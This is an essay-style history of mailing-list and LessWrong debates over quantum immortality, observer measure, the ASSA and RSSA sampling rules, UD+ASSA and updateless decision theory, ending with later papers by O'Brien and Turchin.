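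$$p(Y|X) = \frac{\text{measure of observations with both } X \text{ and } Y}{\text{measure of observations with } X}$$

Standish had argued that Jack Mallah can use measure to predict how old he will see Joe Schmoe get, but not how old he will see himself get, because Jack is not independent of himself. Mallah replied that if their lifespans follow the same distribution, a very old Jack is exactly as probable as a very old Joe, given that the observer is Jack, both men are alive, and he sees both ages. He added that Standish could say that ASSA was false, but not that it gave no answer.

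That is correct, but the symmetry comes from requiring Joe to be alive. Without that condition, Jack might observe that Joe is dead, but he can never observe that he himself is dead. The formula is a tautology, since it only defines a fraction, but using that fraction to decide what will happen to me next is an assumption.

George Levy defended RSSA in January 2000 as the first-person view. His example was a flight from New York to Los Angeles with one chance in a thousand of a crash and one in a thousand of a hijacking to Havana. An onlooker would give the passenger a 99.8% chance of reaching Los Angeles. Levy argued that the passenger should leave out the crash and say 99.9%. Mallah called RSSA a "category error", but his own formula also gives 99.9% for a passenger who has already landed somewhere, so the two rules give different answers only for a passenger still at the gate.

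In July 2000 Mallah told Bostrom that there were two "long-opposed camps", one correct and the other "idiotic", and asked why Bostrom's thesis took no side. Standish thought Bostrom had good reasons for not taking one. He thought the rules answer different questions because they use different reference classes, the sets from which one imagines being drawn. ASSA treats all the moments of a life as equivalent, which he thought was wrong when the question is about age. Mallah wanted the reference class to include every observer.

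Bostrom's view, which Mallah quoted on August 1, was that if many-worlds is true, wanting something to happen means wanting a high amplitude for the branches where it happens. He said that once we reinterpret our wants this way, we can carry on as before. He was also wary of taking self-sampling too far. In one of his examples, Adam will have billions of descendants unless a wounded deer turns up. If those descendants are going to exist, Adam is an extraordinarily untypical human, so by self-sampling he should expect the deer. Bostrom thought this seemed crazy. Mallah accepted it, provided that Adam knew there were no other worlds or inhabited planets, and said he would act on it himself. Mallah's position is consistent, but anyone who rejects the conclusion about the deer has to explain why self-sampling works better for ages.

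In 2004 Mazer tried to reconcile the rules by having absolute and relative measure determine each other, like the unknowns in a set of simultaneous equations. He suggested testing whether the rules are compatible by drawing a moment by the absolute rule, then drawing its successor by the relative one. If they are compatible, the successors should have the same distribution as the first draws. Ordinary ageing seems to fail this test, because some of the first draws are newborns and none of the successors are. Standish wrote in 2005 that both measures can exist but that the two principles are incompatible, because RSSA samples only the moment of birth absolutely.

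### One life under both rules

Take a person whose measure stays at 1 until age 80 and then halves every ten years. Measured in years at full measure, her life adds up to

$$80 + \int_0^\infty 2^{-t/10}\,dt = 80 + \frac{10}{\ln 2} \approx 94.4$$

About 14.4 of this comes after 80, so under ASSA about 15% of her moments do. By 200 her measure has halved twelve times, to 1/4096, and only about 0.004% of her moments come later, so 250 would be a poor guess at her age.

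Under RSSA, she starts from the age she knows she is. As long as each moment has a successor somewhere, she discards the branches without one and rescales the rest, so her survival probability at each halving is 1 and she expects with certainty to live past 200. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007), Marchal writes that, at least formally, RSSA implies immortality and ASSA does not.

Both results use the same measures, and ASSA predicts an ordinary age for this person. So Mallah's argument from age refutes the claim that her measure never falls, but it does not refute someone who accepts the shrinking tail and applies RSSA to it.

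### Infants and thousand-year-olds

Standish objected on different grounds, arguing that if measure declines with age, the youngest moments have the most of it, so by Mallah's reasoning we should expect to be newborn babies. He had made the same point in his book *Theory of Nothing*, as a *reductio ad absurdum*.

In February 2009, Mallah thought that this confused splitting with dying. The versions you split into as you learn and grow still have all of your measure between them, so only death lowers the total. When Papaioannou asked why he was not four years old, Mallah replied that perhaps 10% of people die between 4 and 30, too few to support any conclusion, and that adulthood lasts longer than childhood anyway. In the example above, the first year of life is as likely as any other before 80, but it has only about 1% of the total measure.

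On February 10 Standish partly gave way, saying Mallah had convinced him that measure may fall slowly enough over the first 80 years to weaken the argument. High infant mortality still bothered him a little, though he accepted that babies might not be conscious until their second year. He wrote that the objection "may be overegged". He maintained his main complaint, that Mallah's case depends on ASSA.

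Papaioannou supported that complaint with an example. If he had done something extremely risky as a child and survived, most of his moments would be childhood ones, but he could not jump back into them. His next moment must be one that has his present moment in its immediate past.

Quentin Anciaux, another member, made the same point with Napoleon. Even if being Napoleon at 30 had $10^{30}$ times the measure of any moment in Anciaux's life, he argued, his own next moment would not be Napoleon's. He asked Mallah whether the measure of a 1,000-year-old was strictly zero. Mallah said it was not, but it was as negligible as the measure of branches where you are king of the demons, and "you might as well forget about it." Anciaux answered that as long as the measure is above zero, however small, the 1,000-year-old will feel as real as Anciaux does now.

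Anciaux is right about how it would feel, and Mallah never denied it. But if any successor is enough for survival, then survival is certain when the branch weight is $10^{-100}$ and impossible when it is exactly zero. A believer has to accept that everything she expects can depend on a difference that no experiment could detect.

### Could measure stay constant?

Mallah thought that believers in general, like Tappenden, tacitly assumed that a person's measure never falls. He argued against this assumption using Boltzmann brains, which form by chance out of fluctuating matter. Shortly after the Big Bang, he argued, the wavefunction already gave some tiny amplitude to every arrangement of particles, including your brain. A brain like yours then had about the same measure as any other chance brain, and the others vastly outnumbered brains like yours. If a person's measure cannot change, the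 others still dominate and evolution cannot make people like us typical, so you should expect to be one of the others.

Anciaux objected that this argument compares the total measure of different kinds of people, which is ASSA reasoning, and so does not count against RSSA. Mallah replied that constant measure was his attempt to state RSSA in well-defined terms. However, constant measure does not seem to be what RSSA's supporters meant. Standish had written in 1999 that the measure in RSSA was most likely the ordinary many-worlds measure, and Papaioannou accepted that it could fall by a factor of $10^{100}$.

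The argument is strong against anyone who does think measure is constant, and the 2009 paper adds a simpler one. Suppose one copy of Bob lived in the distant past, and a million planets later each evolve another. If measure is constant, the million later Bobs share one person's worth of consciousness. Without the early Bob, each would presumably have had a full person's worth, so a stranger who lived long ago would have reduced each one's amount to almost nothing.

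### Tegmark's fading awareness

Tegmark accepted much of the argument from age. If the case for immortality were flawless, he wrote in a comment that Mallah quotes, "I should expect to be the oldest guy on the planet", and this would severely discredit Everett. But he thought the case was flawed because dying is usually gradual. His brain cells would slowly give out and leave him less and less self-aware, until the end was an anticlimax, "sort of like when an amoeba croaks". He thought quantum suicide works because it forces an abrupt transition.

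Mallah replied that the amoeba is irrelevant. What happens in a fading branch doesn't affect the branches where you are fully conscious, which would be the same if the fading branch had ended abruptly. He argued that the measure of the fully conscious branches falls by itself, so you are not immortal.

He also rejected Tegmark's premise that there is exactly one observer before and after the trigger. If the "up" branch alone contains as much consciousness as there was before, a harmless spin measurement, which leaves a living observer in both branches, doubles the amount of consciousness. Measuring a spin would then be morally equivalent to having a baby, and because our measure would grow throughout life, we should again expect to be very old.

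Standish read the amoeba passage as a description of what immortality might be like, though Tegmark did write of a final "death". According to Standish, the theory predicts only a "good innings", followed by something unpredictable, such as senility, rebirth as someone else or uploading to a computer. This fits RSSA better than a healthy old age does. Most of a failing mind's possible next moments are slightly worse than its current one, so someone who follows the most likely path from moment to moment should expect to decline gradually. Tegmark's point therefore removes the expectation of reaching 300 in good health, but under RSSA there is still a next moment as long as any awareness remains.

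### Is survival evidence for many-worlds?

Expecting to survive is different from treating past survival as evidence. Mallah used his example of 200 experimenters among ten billion people to argue that survivors gain no evidence from having survived. He made one exception, for a lone observer who survives many trials and then lives for a long time.

How long this lone observer lives after the experiment matters. Suppose she is 40 and survives ten pulls of the quantum gun, a 1 in 1024 chance. If she then lives another 40 years, moments after the experiment are only about twice as probable under many-worlds as in a single world. If she lives another four million years, those moments make up 99% of her measure under many-worlds, while in a single world she still has about a one in a thousand chance of surviving to have them. Even then, Mallah says, another pull would halve her measure again.

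The physicist Don Page argued in *Observational Consequences of Many-Worlds Quantum Theory* (1999) that anyone then reading his paper who was still alive in 2100 and remembered his prediction would have strong evidence for many-worlds. Such a long life is very improbable in a single history, but under many-worlds it is sure to happen in some branch. Page had first heard the prediction in 1982 from the physicist Edward Teller, who seemed to regard it as a *reductio ad absurdum*, but Page disagreed.

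Finney told the list about the paper on April 29, 1999, in *Recent paper on MWI*. Mallah replied the next day and copied in Page, hoping to persuade him to answer before publishing. Mallah argued that the fraction of observers who live to 2100 is no larger under many-worlds, so anyone who gets there has just been lucky.

Page posted a second version on May 3, three days later. The abstract of the first version had included, as an example, the question of whether you may expect to observe anything long after your life expectancy. In the revised *Observational Consequences of Many-Worlds Quantum Theory*, Page removed this example and the passage on survival, and thanked Mallah, whom he had not mentioned in the first version. Mallah said in 2009 that Page had recanted. These changes make that a fair inference about the argument, but the paper contains no explicit retraction and does not show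 what Page came to believe about his own survival.

Page kept the part of his argument about the creation of observers. In one of his toy models, World A has a measure of almost 1 and contains $10^{10}$ observers, who see a contracting universe. World B has a measure of $10^{-30}$ and contains $10^{90}$ observers, who see an expanding one. If only one world is real, it is almost certainly A. If both are real, multiplying each world's measure by its number of observers gives $10^{10}$ for A and $10^{60}$ for B, so a typical observer sees expansion, as we do. Page returned to this idea in *Can Quantum Cosmology Give Observational Consequences of Many-Worlds Quantum Theory?* (2000). Mallah accepted the weighting, which he said he had been using all along, but he thought it supported other universes of some kind, not many-worlds in particular.

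### The argument returns in 2019

List members discussed the argument from age again in September 2019, and one called it probably the best argument against quantum immortality. He pointed out that someone who lives to 1,000 spends far more years after 100 than before it.

Papaioannou answered that this ignores the copies. Suppose $10^{100}$ copies of you are under 100, all but one then die, and the survivor lives to 1,000. If you did not know your age, you should be almost certain that you were under 100. You would also know that you were going to live to 1,000, and would notice nothing strange as your hundredth birthday approached.

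The other member replied that the deaths change nothing. If every copy is you and one always survives, then you always survive, and most of your years are late ones. He thought that Papaioannou's reasoning needed a soul that enters one copy at random. But if every copy is you, then the $10^{100}$ copies who were under 100 were also you, and their years count too. The survivor's old age then makes up only about nine of every $10^{100}$ years. Papaioannou's other claim, that you would know you were going to live to 1,000, is harder to defend. If the copies are separate people, all but one of those who believed it would be wrong.

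## Accounts of measure after the debates

Mallah held that dying amounts to losing measure, and believers in quantum immortality replied that a survivor loses nothing. Both sides mostly treated measure as a fact about the world. In December 2001 Dai asked whether it might instead be a record of which universes a person cares about.

### A bet between two universes

Dai (2001), in *relevance of the real measure*, imagined only two possible universes, A with a measure of 0.9 and B with a measure of 0.1. Their histories are identical until an experiment, which comes out as "a" in A and "b" in B. Beforehand, someone offers you an even bet of $10 on "a". Weighted by measure, the bet is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 dollars, so the standard advice is to take it. Dai pointed out that this assumes you care about each universe in proportion to its measure. If you cared only about B, you would refuse,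 and he thought you could do so rationally even if B had a measure of zero. Replying that most people bet by measure is circular, because "most" already weights people by measure.

Finney answered that, under the theory, your chance of experiencing what happens in a universe is proportional to that universe's measure, and that without this link the theory would explain nothing. He compared the person who cares only about B to someone in a single world who bets on a 10% outcome because it is the only outcome he cares about. Dai thought the cases were different because evolution would soon eliminate people who bet like that in a single world. In a multiverse, he argued, they would do very well in the universes they cared about, where Finney would do badly. Finney replied that we are more likely to encounter the high-measure worlds, "because that is what measure means."

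Finney also imagined simulating two worlds on a computer and labelling them 0.9 and 0.1. The labels would change nothing for the inhabitants, so he concluded that real measure must be more than a label. He thought that running the first world nine times as often might make the difference in measure real. Dai answered that the inhabitants wouldn't notice that either, and that it was not obvious why they should care nine times as much about a world because someone had run it nine times.

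Dai ended by proposing that all possible universes exist and that there is no objective measure. Each person's utility function weights each universe by how much they care about it, and the choice of weights is arbitrary. A theory of everything would then show how to act given those weights. For example, someone who adopted Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, which favors universes that are quick to compute, should act as if large-scale quantum computation were impossible.

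Finney's link between measure and experience is close to a definition, so it cannot persuade anyone who doubts it. But Dai's proposal is incomplete, because what a person cares about cannot explain why their records of past experiments show spin up nine times in ten. Dai could only say that people in other universes have different records.

George Levy applied the idea to quantum suicide the next day. He argued that a lottery that kills the losers looks justified to someone who considers only their own measure, conditional on their continuing to exist, but that someone who counts their family's welfare should work overtime and buy life insurance. Mallah's "Caring Coefficients" of 2009 resemble Dai's weights, but Mallah built on Greaves, who had reached the idea through Deutsch's work on probability. The resemblance is therefore not evidence that Dai influenced either of them.

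### The same pleasant experience twice

In June 2002 Finney asked whether it is better to run the same very pleasant experience twice, or to run it once along with a slightly less pleasant one. The first has the higher average, but the second offers two different experiences. Finney had no preference. Dai (2002), in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, argued that either preference is reasonable, but that the self-sampling assumption permits only the first.

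In his thought experiment, you are a copy named A1, and an experimenter is about to copy you into A2, B1 and B2. All four copies have to guess the millionth binary digit of π, which none of them knows. The experimenter shows A1 and A2 the right digit and B1 and B2 the wrong one, without saying who is who. A correct guess gives A1, B1 or B2 the very pleasant experience $E_1$, and gives A2 the slightly less pleasant $E_2$. Anyone who guesses wrongly gets nothing and stops running.

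If everyone guesses the digit they see, the A copies win, and the result is one $E_1$ and one $E_2$. If everyone guesses the opposite, the B copies win, and the result is two of $E_1$. Using self-sampling, Dai gave each copy a probability of 1/4 and calculated

$$U(\text{same}) = \tfrac14 U(E_1) + \tfrac14 U(E_2), \qquad U(\text{opposite}) = \tfrac12 U(E_1)$$

If $E_1$ is worth 10 and $E_2$ is worth 9, guessing the same digit scores 4.75 and guessing the opposite scores 5. Self-sampling therefore always favors two of $E_1$, even for someone who values variety. Dai proposed instead that you regard yourself as all four copies at once and compare the two complete results.

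Standish still disagreed, because he thought variety could matter only if you kept the first experience while having the second, and these copies don't. Finney argued that the values of separate experiences must simply add up. The twentieth apple is worth less than the first because by then you are sick of apples, but in 20 separate universes you do best to eat an apple in each. Dai replied that we know about the other branches from theory, and that knowledge can change what we value in our own. He also gave a version in which the copies win prizes for the original, who would rather have a television and a stereo than two televisions. This avoids Finney's objection because one person gets both prizes.

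On June 27 Dai withdrew the claim that self-sampling is incorrect, saying he had probably misused it. The error seems to be in the calculation, which counts only the reward that each copy itself receives. All four copies reason alike, so whichever one you are, guessing the digit you see produces one $E_1$ and one $E_2$. Taking this into account, you can give each copy a probability of 1/4 and still choose variety. The retraction did not affect the idea of choosing for all of one's copies at once, and Dai later returned to it.

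### Weighting moments by their shortest description

An objective measure needs a source, and UD+ASSA offers one that works for all possible universes, including those without quantum mechanics. The name first appears in Finney's *UD + ASSA* (2005), written after Marchal asked members to sum up their favorite theories. "UD" stands for universal distribution. "ASSA" stands for absolute self-sampling assumption, though Finney wrote "selection" instead of "sampling", and is the list's rule of reasoning as if one's present moment were drawn from all observer-moments. Finney's later *Summary of UDASSA* credits ideas from Dai, Schmidhuber and Tegmark.

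The universal distribution starts with a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Feed it a program made of random bits. The measure of a string $x$ is the probability that the machine outputs $x$:

$$m(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,\text{output of } p \,=\, x} 2^{-\text{length}(p)} \approx 2^{-K(x)}$$

Here $K(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$. An observer-moment counts as a string because one could in principle encode a brain's state in bits.

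Suppose the shortest program for one observer-moment is 10 bits long and the shortest for another is 13. Ten coin tosses produce the first program with probability 1/1024, and 13 tosses produce the second with probability 1/8192, so the first moment has eight times the weight. Real programs would be far longer, but each extra bit would still halve the weight.

Finney suspected that the shortest program for a moment like ours has two parts. The first part runs the laws of physics and produces a whole universe, and the second finds the observer in it. Such a program could be much shorter than one that spells out a brain bit by bit, which would explain why we see an orderly universe.

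UD+ASSA reverses Finney's 1998 view that nothing would be lost if 50 of 100 identical computers shut down. Under UD+ASSA, "copies count", even exact ones. If there are two copies of a moment and a separate 13-bit program finds each, both programs output the same string, and its measure doubles from 1/8192 to 1/4096. However, readers of *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA*, Dai's later repost of his objections on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a program may need extra bits to specify which copy to find. With one extra bit, each copy has a measure of 1/16384, and the total is 1/8192 again.

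A quantum split is different from copying. In April 2005 Finney explained that describing a branch takes the additional information of how the quantum event turned out, so each branch has less measure than the universe before the split. An equal split adds one bit to the description and halves the measure. After a harmless spin measurement, there are two observers, each with half the original measure. After one pull of the quantum gun's trigger, there is only one observer, with half the measure. Ten pulls add ten bits and reduce the surviving observer's measure by a factor of 1024, the same loss that Mallah calculated from squared amplitudes.

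UD+ASSA also supports Mallah's argument about age. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney (2005) wrote that it predicts we should almost never find ourselves in moments of unusually low measure, such as being a million-year-old cave man. But UD+ASSA doesn't settle what the experimenter should expect before the trigger is pulled. Finney's rule was that "You are more likely to be a high measure information object", and he admitted that it was vague and had trouble with the passage of time. The rule doesn't cover how to get from one moment to the next, so a believer in RSSA could accept all the weights and still expect to hear the click.

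Finney acknowledged that nobody can compute the distribution exactly and that it depends on the choice of machine. The probabilities that two machines assign to any string differ by at most a constant factor, but that factor could be large enough for one machine to make heads more probable and the other tails. He hoped that someday one machine would turn out to be the obvious choice. In May 2005 Finney quoted a broader complaint by the physicist Paddy Leahy, that we can get whatever answer we like by picking the right measure. Leahy suspected that people in a very complex universe would be writing papers in favor of "natural" measures that reward complexity.

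The distribution also fits badly with many-worlds, as Dai had first pointed out. Many-worlds has simple laws, but it produces so many branches that the program for finding one observer becomes enormous. Finney concluded that almost none of our measure comes from universes of this kind. One possible solution was that many-worlds is false, which would remove the premise of quantum immortality. But a universe with random collapses has the same problem, because its program has to include the result of each collapse. Only a universe whose apparent randomness comes from a short formula avoids this problem, and that formula would determine everything in it, including which people are ever born. Finney did not find any of the solutions very attractive.

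### Dai's case against UD+ASSA

By September 2007 Dai had given up the theory. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, he described a thought experiment in which a mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer from which you cannot escape. The scientist throws a fair ten-sided die, numbered 0 to 9. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you. He then asks you to guess whether it landed on 0, and will support your family if you are right. All the copies are identical and must give the same answer.

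The die then shows 0 for 91 copies of you and something else for nine copies in total. ASSA gives a probability of 91/100 that you are in the universe with the 0. Dai would still answer "not 0", because that supports his family in nine universes instead of one, and the number of copies in each universe has no effect on the family.

Papaioannou observed that the example depends on copying you but not your family, and that a selfish reward would change the result. Finney added that if the copies had lived apart for a few days, it would be compelling to think you were probably in the larger group, yet you would still answer "not 0". He concluded from this that the example was flawed. Dai drew the opposite conclusion, asking why we should calculate the probability if we end up ignoring it.

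The 0.91 is redundant here, but not wrong. All 91 copies answer together and the family gets paid once, so each copy should claim only 1/91 of the credit. This gives 0.91/91 = 0.01 for answering "0" and 0.09 for answering "not 0", which is Dai's ratio of one to nine. His example refutes betting directly on ASSA probabilities, but someone can stop betting that way and still accept the probabilities.

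His other objections concern the distribution itself. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, argued that there are infinitely many universal machines and nobody knows what could justify choosing one. He added that computable structures are only a small part of mathematics, and that we shouldn't give the rest zero weight unless we're sure it doesn't exist. He feared that an AI built on UD+ASSA would never accept evidence of anything non-computable. He had tried measuring structures by the length of their descriptions in set theory instead, but then he had to choose a set theory. He concluded that without ASSA there is nothing to sample, so there is no need for an objective measure. The weights can express how much one cares about each outcome, as he had proposed in 2001.

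In *What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?* (October 2007), members discussed an odd consequence of the theory, that a large arrow pointing at you would increase your measure by making you easier to find. Dai didn't think this was devastating. All else being equal, a believer should want the arrow, but the resources for building it might do more good elsewhere.

### Deciding without a sampling rule

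In 2009 Dai published updateless decision theory, which selects a policy, a rule for responding to every possible observation, before taking any particular observation into account. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a version in which the agent gives each policy $f$ the score

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

where $E$ is a possible history of the world, $U(E)$ is its value to the agent, and $M(f,E)$ is how likely the agent thinks that history is if it adopts $f$. The agent finds the policy with the highest score, then does whatever that policy prescribes for what it observes.

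For the ten-sided die, if supporting the family is worth 1, "always answer 0" scores 0.1 and "always answer not 0" scores 0.9. The agent never needs to know which copy it is. For the puzzle about π, the same method compares the two complete sets of rewards, as Dai had wanted to do in 2002.

Under this theory, the experimenter facing the quantum gun doesn't need to ask what she should expect. But the theory doesn't determine what she should do, because $U$ can value the branches together in any way she likes. She gets Mallah's answer if she values the total good life across all branches, and the believer's if she cares only that the remaining lives go well on average. Dai's approach therefore leaves no basis for Mallah's claim that the believer has miscalculated or for the believer's claim that physics guarantees her a future.

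UD+ASSA's descent from the list is well documented. In *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA*, Dai recalls coming up with UD+ASSA and moving away from it before he developed the decision theory. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Paul Christiano appears to have reinvented the proposal in 2011 and credited Dai after Dai commented on his post. The theory therefore spread beyond the list partly through independent reinvention.

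### Three intuitions about copies

On LessWrong, Roko asked readers how much they valued extra copies of themselves with whom they would never interact. Most said they valued them very little. He replied that on many-worlds, somebody who doesn't value such copies should not object to a quantum device that kills him in half the branches and pays him in the rest. Dai responded by summarizing three intuitions that cannot all be kept: we value copies in other branches, we don't value copies elsewhere in space, and we ought to value both alike. He wrote that to stop valuing copies in other branches is "the position of 'quantum immortality'". Roko chose to value copies everywhere. Counting exact copies in UD+ASSA leads to the same position. Treating the two kinds of copies differently makes our values look arbitrary, but Dai thought this might not matter much if human values are complicated anyway.

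One reader objected that people also refuse deadly gambles in a single world, so their refusal doesn't show that they value copies. Another said that valuing copies in other branches could mean two things: before a split, a person may want both of her possible successors to live, and after it, she may care about her counterpart in the other branch. The quantum gun case requires only the first, which she can want without caring about strangers who happen to resemble her. This suggests a reason to treat branches and distant copies differently, since only the people in the branches will have been her. A believer in quantum immortality has to reject even the modest wish for both successors to live, or say that one successor satisfies it.

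### What rejecting immortality might cost

Academic philosophers have continued the argument mostly without the list. In *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, which *Synthese* accepted in 2025, Mark O'Brien puts Tegmark on one side and Carroll, Papineau and Wallace on the other. He cites neither the list nor Mallah, Dai or Turchin. He argues that rejecting quantum immortality is tenable, but requires beliefs that an "austere" Everettian, who believes in the wavefunction and as little else as possible, would rather avoid.

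O'Brien first considers whether a survivor has evidence for many-worlds. Papineau says no, because many-worlds guarantees that there is a survivor but not that it will be me. The philosopher Roger White argued similarly that many universes would make it more likely that some universe permits life, but not that this one does. O'Brien thinks that either both arguments succeed or both fail. Accepting them means giving up a popular explanation of why the constants of physics suit life, which is that there are many universes and we could only find ourselves in a habitable one. But Carroll, Papineau and Wallace have all indicated that they find such explanations viable.

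He also raises a problem about personal identity. After an ordinary spin measurement, I learn something when I find I am the observer who saw up, because I could have been the one who saw down. After the quantum gun experiment, there is nobody else I could have been, so "I am the survivor" is a tautology. It is informative only on a view like David Lewis's, on which two people existed all along and looked identical until the branches diverged. That view requires a hidden fact about which of them I was. Carroll explicitly rejects any essence that would determine this, and Wallace suspects there may be no fact of the matter.

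Mallah's comparison of survivors with all observers is another way to deny that survivors have evidence. It requires a rule for weighting observers, but no hidden facts about who is who. O'Brien's austere Everettians could use it, although they would then have to defend something like ASSA.

O'Brien finds that, for expectations about the future, the opponents must either accept Lewis's view of identity or hold that some ways of valuing branches are objectively irrational. Wallace, whose derivation of the Born rule from principles of rational choice is the most detailed available, admits that he has no conclusive argument. O'Brien explains that the derivation can't provide one because it starts from a set of possible rewards, while the dispute is about whether a branch without me belongs in that set when I consider only my own experience. He concludes that if neither option is acceptable,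 there is no fact about who is right.

O'Brien then tries to break the tie with a story. Physicists discover that the world's fusion reactors should trigger vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and kill everyone without warning. By their theory it should happen within five minutes, yet the reactors have been running for over twenty years. People are terrified at first but gradually come to believe they will always survive. O'Brien takes this as a sign that immortality is the more livable belief.

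The story follows only the branches where the belief never fails, and O'Brien concedes that nearly all of these people's successors are dead and have no preferences. People who decided that the reactors were harmless would feel just as comfortable. On Mallah's account, they would also have the better explanation, because twenty uneventful years would be ordinary if the reactors were harmless but extremely rare if they were deadly, whether or not many-worlds is true. O'Brien has the scientists search for a better theory and fail, but those twenty years would be a strong reason to keep looking.

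### Can forgetting restore lost measure?

*Forever and Again* (Turchin, 2018) responds directly to Mallah. Turchin cites Marchal, Mallah's paper, Higgo's essay, and Dai's 2009 post on updateless decision theory, but no discussions from the list. He defends a wider claim, "multiverse immortality", which assumes only that the universe is large enough to contain a continuation of every moment of your life and that an exact copy of you is you.

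One of Turchin's replies is that the loss of measure matters only for certain preferences. A mother who needs $1,000 to treat her child gains nothing from a quantum lottery that leaves the child without money or a mother in nine worlds out of ten. Someone who cares only about what he will feel can ignore those worlds. Levy drew a similar contrast in 2001. Turchin also writes that updateless decision theory opposes the lottery, because the world would soon be empty if everyone played. But that follows only if the agent's utility function counts empty worlds as bad.

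Turchin's more original reply is that measure can rise again. Suppose two women, Alice1 and Alice2, have identical memories except that Alice1 remembers her first cup as green and Alice2 remembers hers as yellow. If both forget the color, they become the same person, and Alice1's measure has doubled. If one of them then died, the measure would return to where it started. Each forgotten bit doubles the measure, so forgetting a thousand bits multiplies it by about $10^{300}$, enough to make up for 1,000 pulls of the quantum gun. A dying mind becomes simpler, so he suggests that it merges with more and more other minds.

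Turchin points out that a person could then gain measure by deliberately damaging their memory. He considers this absurd and takes it as a reason not to multiply utility by measure. He also doubts that the merging works in many-worlds, as opposed to a very large universe with separate copies. This doubt seems justified, because even if both Alices forget the cup, the rest of the world still contains traces of its color, which keep the branches apart.

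A simpler objection also applies in a large universe. The two Alices have one unit of measure each before they forget and two units between them afterwards, so forgetting has created no new consciousness. Alice1's measure has doubled only because the name now covers both women, and if one of them dies, half the total is lost. Mallah could accept everything Turchin says about memory and still count that loss as a death.

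The doubling for each lost bit also follows from the universal distribution, which gives a moment twice the measure if its shortest description is one bit shorter. But Turchin doesn't mention UD+ASSA. He cites a similar argument that Toby Pereira used in 2017 against the existence of very complex minds.

Turchin also disputes Mallah's claim that survivors learn nothing about many-worlds. If 200 people try the experiment, some should survive about eight rounds even in a single world. He puts the chance that anyone survives 20 rounds at 1 in 4,096 (200 divided by $2^{20}$ is nearer 1 in 5,200), so a survivor would have evidence of a much larger reality. Page made the same argument on a larger scale in 1999, and Mallah's reply, that many-worlds doesn't increase the share of observers who survive, still applies.
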